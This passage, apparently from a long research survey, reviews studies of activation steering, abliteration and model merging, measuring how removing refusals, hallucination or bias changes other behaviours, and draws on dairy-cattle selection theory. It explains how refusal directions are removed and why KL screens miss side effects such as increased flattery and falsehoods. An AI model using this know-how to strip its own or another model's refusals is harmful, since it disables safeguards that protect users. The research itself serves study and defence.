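These findings are compatible with emergent misalignment. One explanation that fits both is that training has broad effects when the examples imply a general character or a set of reasons, and narrow effects when the model can get the examples right by learning a local habit. Insecure code that the user didn't ask for suggests a malicious assistant, and good advice about other people's dilemmas suggests a principled one. Training on cases that closely resemble a test may teach the model little more than how to answer that test. Nobody has shown that this explanation is right, and it doesn't yet predict which new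 datasets will have broad effects.

Training can also change the target trait only in contexts similar to the training data. A model trained on bleak stories might stop adding happy endings to fiction but remain just as upbeat about a user's failing business. A developer who checks only stories would conclude that the positivity is gone, so tests for positivity should also cover advice, feedback and factual questions.

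## Measuring side effects across many behaviors at once

Most studies of edited models check only a few side effects. The most complete measurements come from steering, because a researcher can steer dozens of behaviors one at a time without retraining the model, and score every answer for all the other behaviors.

Steering changes activations rather than weights, but some kinds of steering are equivalent to editing weights. Removing a direction from the activations at every layer has the same effect as abliteration, so results from that kind of steering also apply to abliterated models. Adding a fixed vector at one layer is equivalent to adding a constant to that layer's output. A merge changes weights in every layer, and the effect of those changes on the activations depends on the text. Steering experiments can therefore suggest which behaviors are easy to disturb and which tend to change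 together, but they can't be used to predict how much a particular merge will change them.

### How the cross-effect matrix works

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviors, including writing unit tests, showing empathy and declining borderline requests. They built a cross-effect matrix, a table of how much steering each behavior changes every other, for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 67 behaviors do not include flattery or forced positivity.

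For each behavior, they took about 50 pairs of prompts, one version calling for the behavior and the other for its absence. The difference between the average activations on the two versions, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction v. While the model wrote, they changed the activations h at one middle layer to

h′ = h + α n v

where n is the typical size of the activations at that layer and α is the steering strength. A positive α amplifies the behavior and a negative one suppresses it.

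They then built the matrix in four steps:

1. They found the widest range of α over which the model's text stayed coherent.
2. At five strengths within that range, the model wrote four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts covered six situations, including ambiguous requests, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, so that each behavior had a chance to appear.
3. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
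4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as α increased. The average slope across prompts is the entry M_ij, the effect of steering behavior i on behavior j.

The measurements took about 128,000 answers per model. To compare behaviors with different steering ranges, Ong and colleagues multiplied each slope by the width of its range. The result is the total change from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification, so steering an unmodified model to full strength in one direction produces about half that change.

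Steering reliably changed 52 of the behaviors it targeted in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The others stayed in the matrix only as possible side effects.

Several checks suggest that the entries reflect real effects. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. In a small test, random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The straight lines also fitted reasonably well. A test for curvature detected it in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but it was slight. This supports treating effects as roughly proportional to the size of an edit, at least while the text stays coherent.

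The scoring has weaker support. A second judge, from another model family, agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but two language models can share a mistake. One of the researchers also rated 20 answers for each of 15 prominent behaviors, by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. Agreement reached the planned threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviors: detecting harmful intent, empathy, using analogies and explaining things simply.

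### Most side effects run from terse to elaborate

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The typical effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range. The table shows some of the largest effects in Gemma-3-4B.

| Steered behavior | Behavior that changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
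| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Volunteering suggestions | +1.09 |
| Working toward a concrete fix | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Answering only what the user asked | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defenses to code | Volunteering suggestions | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Explaining things simply | +0.89 |
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Writing punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

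Nearly all of these are changes in how much the model elaborates. Across the whole matrix, one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in all three models. At one end of this pattern, the model volunteers suggestions, gives examples and explains things step by step, while at the other it gives short, punchy answers.

Ong and colleagues also estimated how many independent patterns the matrix contains, using the participation ratio:

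(Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

Each σ² is the variance that one pattern accounts for. The ratio would be 1 if a single pattern accounted for all the variance, and 10 if ten patterns shared it equally. With all behaviors on a common scale, the ratio was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled versions of the matrix.

Overlapping definitions could produce such a pattern, since a judge may find it hard to tell thoroughness from giving examples. But that overlap would also affect ordinary, unsteered answers, where the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance in scores. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so a judge that rewarded long answers can't explain it either. Still, two of the behaviors that define the pattern, volunteering suggestions and giving examples, failed the comparison with human ratings.

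The pattern also explains individual side effects less well than the 64% suggests, because a few large effects contribute most of the variance. Nearly half of the significant side effects came mostly from sources other than this pattern. For four core safety behaviors, including refusal, the pattern accounted for a little over 40% of the squared effects in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen.

When Ong and colleagues steered one behavior, the size of the side effect on another depended much more on which behavior was affected than on which was steered. The affected behavior explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, and the steered behavior explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviors are evidently easy to disturb, whatever the edit. This is probably the finding most likely to carry over to merges, though nobody seems to have tested that.

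### Why steering can be asymmetric when selection isn't

Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs in which steering either behavior significantly changed the other. There were 39 such opposite-sign pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. A stricter test on both effects at once confirmed the opposite signs in 174 of the 182 pairs that had enough data.

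This seems to contradict the theory of correlated response. The genetic covariance matrix G is symmetric, because the covariance between two traits is the same in either order. So if selecting for thoroughness raises uncertainty, selecting for uncertainty must also raise thoroughness.

The two results are compatible because steering and selection are different operations. For small changes, steering along the direction v_i changes trait j by

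g_jᵀv_i

where the gradient g_j now lists how trait j responds to each activation. Steering the other way changes trait i by g_iᵀv_j. These two products involve different gradients and different directions, so nothing forces them to match. They would match if each steering direction were the gradient of its own trait, but researchers get directions by comparing prompts, and the prompts differ in other ways too. Asking a model to be thorough may well prompt it to add caveats, while asking it to admit doubt may lead it to hedge and stop there.

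Selection compares candidates within a pool, and there the covariance g_jᵀΣg_i, derived earlier for weights, is the same in either order.

Both can be true, for example, in a model with only two activations. Thoroughness depends only on the first activation, with gradient (1, 0), and uncertainty disclosure depends only on the second, with gradient (0, 1). The steering directions, not scaled to length 1 here, are (1, 1) for thoroughness and (−0.5, 1) for uncertainty. Each candidate in the pool contains random, independent amounts of both edits, each with variance 1.

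| | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Steer toward thoroughness | +1 | +1 |
| Steer toward uncertainty disclosure | −0.5 | +1 |
| Select for thoroughness, per point gained | +1 | +0.4 |
| Select for uncertainty disclosure, per point gained | +0.25 | +1 |

The covariance in this pool is 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5. The variances are 1.25 for thoroughness and 2 for uncertainty, so selecting for one more point of thoroughness raises uncertainty by 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and selecting for one more point of uncertainty raises thoroughness by 0.5/2 = 0.25. Both changes must have the same sign because each is the same covariance divided by a variance. If the variance of the uncertainty edit's amount were 4 instead, the covariance would be −1, and selecting for either trait would lower the other.

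The same arithmetic turns any cross-effect matrix into a forecast for a pool. If every candidate contains independent random amounts of the steered edits, each with variance s², and the effects add, then

Cov(t_j, t_k) = s² × Σ M_ij M_ik

with the sum running over the edits i. This is the formula for merges again, with steering edits in place of parents. It also shows why someone planning a search for fewer refusals can't just look up what happened when researchers steered refusals. That row of the matrix describes one particular edit, while the outcome of selection depends on every edit that varies in the pool.

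### Forecasting a side effect before making the edit

Measuring a whole matrix takes many evaluations, so the usual shortcut is to compute the cosine similarity of two behaviors' directions and assume that similar directions have similar effects. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't correctly predict both effects when behavior A's effect on B has the opposite sign from B's effect on A.

For behaviors left out of the fitting, Ong and colleagues found that plain cosine similarity explained only 6% of the variance in side effects for Gemma-3-4B, 1% for Gemma-3-12B and 19% for Qwen. The best of five variants reached 23%, but which variant worked best depended on the model and could not be known without first measuring the matrix. Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a safety check. Its correlation with the actual effect on refusals was between −0.10 and −0.02, so low similarity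 is no evidence that an edit will leave refusals unchanged.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behavior and the affected behavior differently. It has two parts, both fitted to ordinary answers with no steering. The first is a probe r_j for each behavior, which estimates from a later layer's activations how strongly an answer shows that behavior. The second is a map W, which predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where the steering happens. The forecast is

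M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

In effect, the map propagates the edit forward through the model and the probe is used in place of the gradient, so the forecast can differ between the two orders.

For the tenth of side effects that the forecast predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity got the sign right for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. Cosine similarity may therefore be useful for predicting the sign of the effects it ranks as largest, even though it predicts little of the matrix as a whole.

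The forecast also missed most of the large effects. The 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest included only 18% to 23% of those that were actually largest, although it had the sign right for at least 90% of the ones it identified. How much each behavior usually changes, regardless of the edit, was a better predictor of size.

For a new edit, the forecast's average rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39 on the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably, but only 0.22 to 0.30 on all 67. In the fine-tuning contest described earlier, the best outside forecast reached 0.36, though the tasks aren't directly comparable. On the reliably detected behaviors, copying the measured side effects of the most similar steered behavior did better, at 0.47 to 0.52. Copying requires a matrix of side effects measured on the same model, but measuring a few dozen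 edits once may be more useful than a clever forecast.

### What changes when steering removes refusals, hallucination or bias

Ong and colleagues mostly measured style and working habits. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, concentrated on safety. Their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers nine areas, which they call perspectives:

- refusal of harmful requests
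- implicit bias, such as stereotyping in multiple-choice questions
- explicit bias, meaning agreement with toxic statements
- intrinsic hallucination, meaning answers that conflict with a supplied text
- extrinsic hallucination, meaning invented facts
- social behaviors, which include flattery, favoring a brand, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and quietly changing a user's meaning when rewording a text
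- normative judgment, which covers everyday morality and political views

They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to refuse less and, separately, to show less of each kind of hallucination and bias. They used five steering methods and measured the side effects with

Entanglement = √( (1/n) × Σ (y′_d − y_d)² )

where y_d is the original score on test d, y′_d is the steered score, and the sum covers the n tests outside the area they were steering. Squaring makes large changes count for more. If one of four tests moves by 20 points and the others stay put, the entanglement is 10 points, the same as if all four had moved by 10. It also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss.

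The table gives the average entanglement in percentage points, leaving out political views.

| Area affected | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Everyday morality | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

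Removing refusals changed social behaviors the most, and 99% of that entanglement came from changes for the worse. Models flattered users more and did more to keep them talking. Social behaviors were also the most sensitive to this edit in two smaller Qwen models. These results are the most direct evidence so far that removing refusals can increase flattery, though the tests were scored by a language model whose judgments agreed only moderately well with people's.

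The averages probably understate the effects of a successful edit, because only five of the 14 refusal edits behind them made a model answer most of the harmful requests in the validation set. Those five either removed the refusal direction, which is the same operation as abliteration, or reset it to its usual level on harmless requests. The other nine added a vector at some layer and hardly changed refusals.

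Most of the entanglement in epistemic integrity came from improvements, which is surprising because abliterated models consistently lose points on TruthfulQA. But this area combines TruthfulQA with the test of rewording a user's text, so a gain on the rewording test could hide a loss on TruthfulQA.

The effects of removing refusals on morality and explicit bias depended on the model. Llama got much worse at both, while Qwen barely changed.

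Successful hallucination edits usually had small side effects, but some had large ones. Reducing intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across models, the shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. In one version of the experiment, the same kind of edit also left Llama partly jailbroken, more biased and less moral, although the edit was not intended to weaken its refusals.

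Edits meant to reduce bias closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score on bias, but they also changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias.

Siu and colleagues hypothesize that the cause may be superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons. The late-2026 findings that most neurons have one main function make this explanation less likely. Directions that pick up more than one behavior would produce similar results without superposition.

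### Steering with and without a KL filter

To choose each edit in *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues tried the method at a series of layers, and at several strengths if it had a strength setting, and kept the version that did best on the target trait. Normally they first discarded any candidate with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless instructions, and all the figures in the table come from these filtered searches. They then repeated the searches without the filter.

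Without the filter, edits against refusals and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. The settings that won each search suggest that the filter reduced entanglement partly by discarding edits that worked. The table shows how often the winning refusal edits made a model answer harmful requests in the validation set.

| Model and method | With the filter | Without the filter |
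|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at one layer (PCA) | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adding vectors at several layers (LAT) | 1% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, removing the refusal direction (DIM) | No candidate passed | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction (DIM) | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the refusal direction (DIM) | 78% | 78% |

In the last two rows, the best candidate passed the filter anyway, so the filter made no difference, good or bad. The same was true of all five methods on Qwen. A fair test of the filter would compare edits that remove the same number of refusals, and Siu and colleagues' averages don't do that. (They also tried steering only on prompts that resemble the target cases, which gave a better trade-off for refusals and hallucination.)

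An edit can also pass the filter and still have many side effects. Among edits that passed, social behaviors moved by 12.9 points on average. A model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions can stay almost the same while the model becomes more likely to agree with a user's dubious opinion.

These experiments were searches, so they resemble the problem of selecting an edited model more closely than most experiments do. But Siu and colleagues, like Hammoud and colleagues with their merges, measured side effects only for the candidates they selected, so their results can't show how much of the side effects came from selection and how much from steering itself.

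### "I don't know" and "I won't"

Models decline some questions because an answer would be harmful and others because they can't give a reliable one. Users generally want to keep the second kind, called abstention. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two kinds can change separately.

They looked for an abstention direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using three kinds of harmless but unanswerable questions: questions with missing evidence, math problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. Each kind gave a somewhat different direction, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57, so they extracted the component the three had most in common. Adding this component made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions from a separate test, all of which the models had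 answered before.

The abstention and refusal directions were only partly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.68, and they produced different kinds of reply. When Llama was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, steering it toward abstention produced a reply that there was no record of any such person, while steering it toward refusal produced "I can't provide information on that."

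Even so, subtracting the abstention direction broke refusals, although no harmful requests had been used to make it. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the subtraction. Afterward, Llama failed to refuse 88% of them, Qwen 72% and Gemma 100%. Not all of these replies were harmful, but the share of harmful replies rose from at most 3% to 84% in Llama, 36% in Qwen and 94% in Gemma. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left that share at 6% or less. In Llama and Gemma, subtracting the abstention direction broke more refusals than subtracting the refusal direction did.

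Lim and colleagues then removed the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with the refusal direction. This weakened the effect substantially in Qwen and Gemma but left Llama almost unchanged, at 87%. Of two other models built on the same Llama base, one fell from 97% to 96% and the other from 91% to 79%.

The difference between directions and gradients may explain why this fix is incomplete. The side effect on refusal depends on the gradient of refusal, and an edit can be perpendicular to the refusal direction without being perpendicular to that gradient. In the model with two activations, removing the overlap with the uncertainty direction (−0.5, 1) from the thoroughness direction (1, 1) leaves (1.2, 0.6). This new direction is perpendicular to the uncertainty direction, but steering along it still raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.6 points, compared with 1 point before.

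The experiment has some limits. In Llama and Qwen, the added vector was 65% as long as a typical activation, a much larger change than most people would want to make. The direction may also capture a general tendency to hold back, since adding it made the models abstain too much in open-ended conversation. Lim and colleagues tested whether suppressing abstention weakens refusal, but not whether suppressing refusal weakens abstention.

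*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the reverse effect. The study used 213 sets of closely matched prompts. Each set included a request for something the model can't know, such as a made-up person's phone number, and a request for something it shouldn't share, such as a real person's phone number, along with two similar prompts it could answer. In six models, the average shift in activations from answerable to unknowable prompts resembled the shift from answerable to unsafe prompts, with peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79.

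A classifier trained to recognize safety refusals also recognized knowledge-based ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism shared by both kinds first triggers the refusal, and the model's last layers then determine the reason for it. They think safety refusals rely more on the shared mechanism.

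If that is right, an edit that removes safety refusals could easily weaken the shared part and make the model less likely to admit ignorance. Kabir and Tiganj's abliterated Qwen2.5-7B, which invented answers more often than the original, fits this account, but their abliterated Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. Recognizing a refusal is also different from causing one, so the classifiers can't show whether this account is correct. Testing it would require an experiment like Lim and colleagues' in reverse, which subtracts the refusal direction and counts how often the model still says that it doesn't know.

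## Holding other behaviors steady during the search

A developer who knows that removing refusals tends to increase falsehoods can score merged models on both and use both scores in the search. In the mid-twentieth century, breeders worked out how to select on several traits at once. Their theory also shows when protecting one trait makes an unmeasured one worse.

### Selection indices

In 1943, the animal breeder L. N. Hazel published the selection index, which combines an animal's measurements into a single score:

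I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measured trait and each b is its weight. The breeder first decides what a unit of each trait is worth, lists these values as w, and then calculates the weights:

b = P⁻¹Gw

P is the covariance matrix of the measured scores, and G is the genetic covariance matrix from Lande's equation. The weights differ from the values because measurements are noisy. If the traits were uncorrelated, each weight would be the trait's value times its heritability, so a trait with a heritability of 0.04 would get a weight of only 4% of its value. When traits are correlated, a trait with a value of zero can still get some weight, because its score helps predict a valuable one.

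A developer can estimate both matrices for a pool of merges by scoring every candidate twice, using different prompts each time. The covariances within one round give P, and the covariances between the two rounds give G, because the noise in the two rounds is unrelated.

In 1959, Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog showed how to hold a trait fixed instead of giving it a value. Their restricted index uses the weights that bring the most overall gain while keeping zero covariance between the index and the protected trait's true values, so that trait shouldn't change on average.

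Holding traits fixed can greatly reduce the overall gain from selection. In one simulated population with four traits, an ordinary index should raise overall merit by about 17.8 units in one round. Holding the first trait fixed cuts this to 6.9, holding two fixed cuts it to 5.5, and holding three fixed cuts it to 4.1. Of the 10.9 units lost by fixing the first trait, 7.9 are the improvement that trait would have contributed. The other 3 or so are lost by passing over animals that were good in other ways.

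### Milk and fertility in dairy cattle

A trait left out of a selection index can worsen as breeders improve other traits, as fertility did in American dairy cows. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average Holstein's annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, while the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days.

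Selection caused most of this decline. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota has kept a line of unselected Holsteins under the same conditions as a line selected for milk. The unselected line's yield and fertility stayed level, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Ma and colleagues also compared the two lines' DNA. Among the regions that selection had changed, those containing fertility genes showed a stronger trade-off between milk yield and fertility than the genome as a whole.

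*Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that better management did not fully make up for inherited loss of fertility, though breeders had assumed it would.

The genetic correlation behind the decline in fertility looks weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites estimates from 2014 of −0.18 and −0.15 between protein yield and two measures of fertility, though some other estimates are about twice as large. Breeders selected in the same direction for decades, so the effects of even a weak correlation accumulated.

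Fertility also has a very low heritability, about 0.02 to 0.04, but this didn't prevent its decline. The 

formula for the correlated response uses the heritability of the selected trait and the spread of inherited values in the other trait. Low heritability mostly means that luck and management hide the inherited differences between cows, which can still be large. This makes a decline harder to notice. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that, among first-time mothers under the same breeding program, those in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

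The US Department of Agriculture had no genetic evaluation for fertility until 2003. That August, it added daughter pregnancy rate, the share of nonpregnant cows that conceive in each three-week period, to its profit index, Net Merit. *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) gives the new trait 7% of the total emphasis. The table, which uses figures from AgProud (2018), shows how the emphasis changed.

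| Revision of Net Merit | Milk volume (%) | Protein (%) | Daughter pregnancy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5 | 36 | – |
| 2003 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
| 2006 | 0 | 23 | 9 |
| 2010 | 0 | 16 | 11 |
| 2014 | −1 | 20 | 7 |
| 2018 | −1 | 17 | 7 |

The 2014 revision also added two conception rates, worth 3% together.

Fertility has since recovered somewhat, but not only because of the index. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* dates the recovery from 2000, three years before the change. Actual pregnancy rates also rose faster than genetic merit, so better insemination programs must have helped. Selection may also have started helping before 2003, because Net Merit had included the length of a cow's productive life since 1994 and farmers tend to cull cows that don't conceive.

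Better measurement helped later. After American breeders began selecting on DNA markers, pregnancy rate was among the traits that responded most, according to *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds*. The index also added cow survival in 2017, disease resistance in 2018 and feed efficiency in 2021, according to *Lifetime Merit Indexes*, a timeline from CDCB, the council that runs US dairy evaluations.

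### When guarding one trait shifts another

Suppose that models in a pool can lose their refusals either by becoming less careful with facts or by agreeing more readily with the user. If a developer rejects every candidate that asserts more falsehoods, only the second kind remain to choose from, and the selected model may flatter users more than it would have without that rule.

The size of this effect depends on how refusals, falsehoods and agreement with the user correlate with one another. For simplicity, suppose each is measured without noise, in standard deviations (SDs) across the pool. If fewer refusals have a correlation of 0.5 with falsehoods and 0.4 with agreement, a search that scores only refusals raises falsehoods by 0.5 SD and agreement by 0.4 SD for each SD it cuts from refusals.

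To hold Y fixed, the developer selects on

I = X − r_XY × Y

The covariance of this index with Y is r_XY − r_XY, or zero. Its covariance with X is 1 − r_XY², and its covariance with Z is r_XZ − r_XY × r_YZ. Dividing the last by the second gives the change in Z per unit of progress on X:

(r_XZ − r_XY × r_YZ) / (1 − r_XY²)

The table gives the result for several correlations between falsehoods and agreement. The last column applies it to the best of 200 merges. Without a guard, agreement would rise by 1.10 SDs in every row.

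| Correlation of Y and Z | Change in Z per unit of X, with Y fixed | Change in Z for the best of 200 merges |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.73 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

When falsehoods and agreement have a correlation of 0.2, agreement changes by 0.40 per unit of progress with or without the guard on falsehoods. This break-even correlation is always r_XY × r_XZ, here 0.5 × 0.4. Guarding Y also protects Z to some extent if the correlation between them is higher than this, but makes Z worse if it is lower.

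The guard also multiplies progress on refusals by √(1 − r_XY²), reducing it from 2.75 SDs to 2.38, which is why agreement rises by only 0.95 in the third row. To recover the lost progress, the developer would need about 800 merges instead of 200, and agreement would then rise by 1.10 again.

Holding the falsehood score level works less well when the score is noisy. If only half the variance in the score reflects real differences, true falsehoods still rise by about 0.29 per unit of progress even though the measured score stays level, compared with 0.5 if the developer does not constrain the score. A properly calculated restricted index corrects for this by weighting the noisy score more heavily, which further reduces progress.

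Guarding everything isn't practical either. Guarding ten traits that each correlate at 0.3 with refusal reduction, but not with each other, would leave only 32% of the original progress. Real side effects overlap, so the loss would usually be smaller. But someone who wants a model with almost no refusals will have to choose which behaviors to guard.

### What a low KL divergence leaves open

Automated searches for abliterated models usually use only one measure to limit side effects, the average KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. In the example's terms, Y is how much ordinary answers change, and every other behavior is a Z.

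A test on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, shows how little this can protect truthfulness. It compared two abliterated versions. The first was a popular download whose maker took the refusal direction from a fixed layer, 60% of the way through the model, without checking the result. The tester made the second using Arditi and colleagues' procedure, which computes a direction at many points in the model and screens each one. Removing the direction must stop refusals, adding it must cause them, and removing it must leave answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. On that last check, the chosen direction had a KL divergence of 0.034.

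| | Original | Unscreened edit | Screened edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers (%) | 58.4 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| TruthfulQA, best answer is true (%) | 40.3 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| Refusals of 39 prompts | 35 | 7 | 0 |

Careful screening lowered the loss on the first measure from 7.0 to 6.2 points, a reduction of an eighth, while the tester had predicted about three quarters. On the second measure, the two edits differ by six questions out of 817, which could easily be chance.

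One run of each method on one model can't establish the tester's conclusion that nearly all of the loss comes from removing refusals at all. The screened edit also removed more refusals, so it might look better at equal refusal rates. Wollschläger and colleagues avoided about 40% of the loss by training a direction to leave harmless answers alone, a more thorough approach than choosing among ready-made directions. But the test does show that an edit can pass a KL screen and still lower truthfulness by six points.

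A divergence of 0.034 allows more change than it seems to. If a model is evenly split between two next words on every prompt in the set, an edit that shifts the split to about 63:37 each time produces that figure. An average over prompts therefore can't rule out a modest tilt in the same direction on every prompt, such as toward opening replies with praise.

Lowering the limit on KL divergence to a hundredth only cuts the allowed shift to about a tenth, because the divergence grows with the square of a small shift. Two of the Gemma edits that Abliterlitics tested roughly fit this pattern. One had 54 times the other's divergence but lost only about four times as much on TruthfulQA.

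Behavior on other kinds of prompts is harder still to protect. For a small change δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F describes how strongly the model's predictions on the chosen prompts respond to each combination of weight changes. A side effect is approximately g · δ, where g is that behavior's gradient. If the chosen prompts hardly respond to some combination, F is close to zero there, and an edit can move a long way in that direction without raising the divergence. The side effect keeps growing as it moves. Harmless requests probably respond weakly to the removal of a refusal direction, unlike the many TruthfulQA questions that are close to what models refuse.

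A better screen would include prompts on which side effects are likely to appear, such as common misconceptions, questions with false premises and requests for feedback on bad work. It would also measure the largest divergences as well as the average, and score which way the answers moved. The final test would need different questions, because the search would have selected for good results on the ones in the screen. A strict limit can also reject useful candidates. The filter in Siu and colleagues' searches reduced side effects partly by discarding edits that worked.

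### Correcting a steering vector

Researchers have had more success by changing the edit itself. Most of this work aims to preserve refusals while changing something else, but most people searching for uncensored models want the reverse. The same methods could target refusals and protect other behaviors, and Wollschläger and colleagues' trained directions are a step toward that.

The simplest correction removes the part of a steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. If v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

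v − (v · r) r

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights toward traits such as self-awareness and openness, then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. Steering raised the success rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50.

Removing the refusal part left most of the side effect in place. The average shift fell by 15% to 25% in five of the models and by 11% in the smallest. With one type of jailbreak on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

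This is surprising, because in the same five models, similarity to the refusal direction correlated strongly with the change in jailbreak success for that type of jailbreak (between −0.92 and −0.95). Ong and colleagues found almost no such relationship, but most of the behaviors they steered concerned style and working habits, and they didn't use jailbreaks. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild the part that the correction removes. The correlation could also be high because the measured part accompanies other parts that matter more. Jailbreak success doesn't measure truthfulness, so these results don't show whether the corrected vectors also made the models more or less truthful.

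Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by learning which direction to remove. Their method, CAST, uses gradient descent to minimize

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_false − ε₂)

L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words in replies to harmful prompts. L_effect measures how far the corrected vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts that call for the intended behavior. L_false measures any rise in refusal words on harmless prompts. Each ε is a limit, and each λ is a penalty weight that rises while its limit is exceeded and falls otherwise. As in a restricted index, the weights on the protected behaviors take whatever values keep those behaviors steady.

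The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests, in percent, over three steered traits and seven kinds of prompt.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal part removed | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The intended effect averaged 88% to 113% of its original strength, depending on the model. CAST also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had left out of the training.

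They then dropped the constraints one at a time while steering Llama-3.1-8B toward corrigibility, or accepting correction by humans. The original vector had raised jailbreak success by 18.4 points. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, with the intended effect on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Constraints in force | Jailbreak success, points | Intended effect | False refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
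| Both | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| Intended effect only | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| False refusals only | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Removing both constraints improved safety by about two points, but the resulting model refused half of the harmless requests. In the third row, false refusals rose by 9.8 points even though the limit on them was in force. The limit covers a short list of refusal words at the start of replies to the training prompts, whereas in the test another model judged whole replies to different prompts.

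Li and Kasneci also tested general knowledge, math, instruction following and trivia. Scores with the corrected vectors were mostly within a few points of scores with the uncorrected ones, and the largest extra loss was 5.2 points, on instruction following. They didn't use TruthfulQA. They steered toward flattery in one experiment but didn't test whether steering toward something else changed flattery.

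Each vector also needs its own correction. A flattery vector changed jailbreak success by +10.6 points. Removing the average of the directions learned for the three main traits reduced this effect to +4.7 points, while a correction learned for the flattery vector instead brought it to −5.5. Learning a correction takes about 90 minutes on a data-center graphics card, so the method is better suited to repairing the model a search selects than to screening hundreds of candidates.

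### Choosing which parts of a merge to keep

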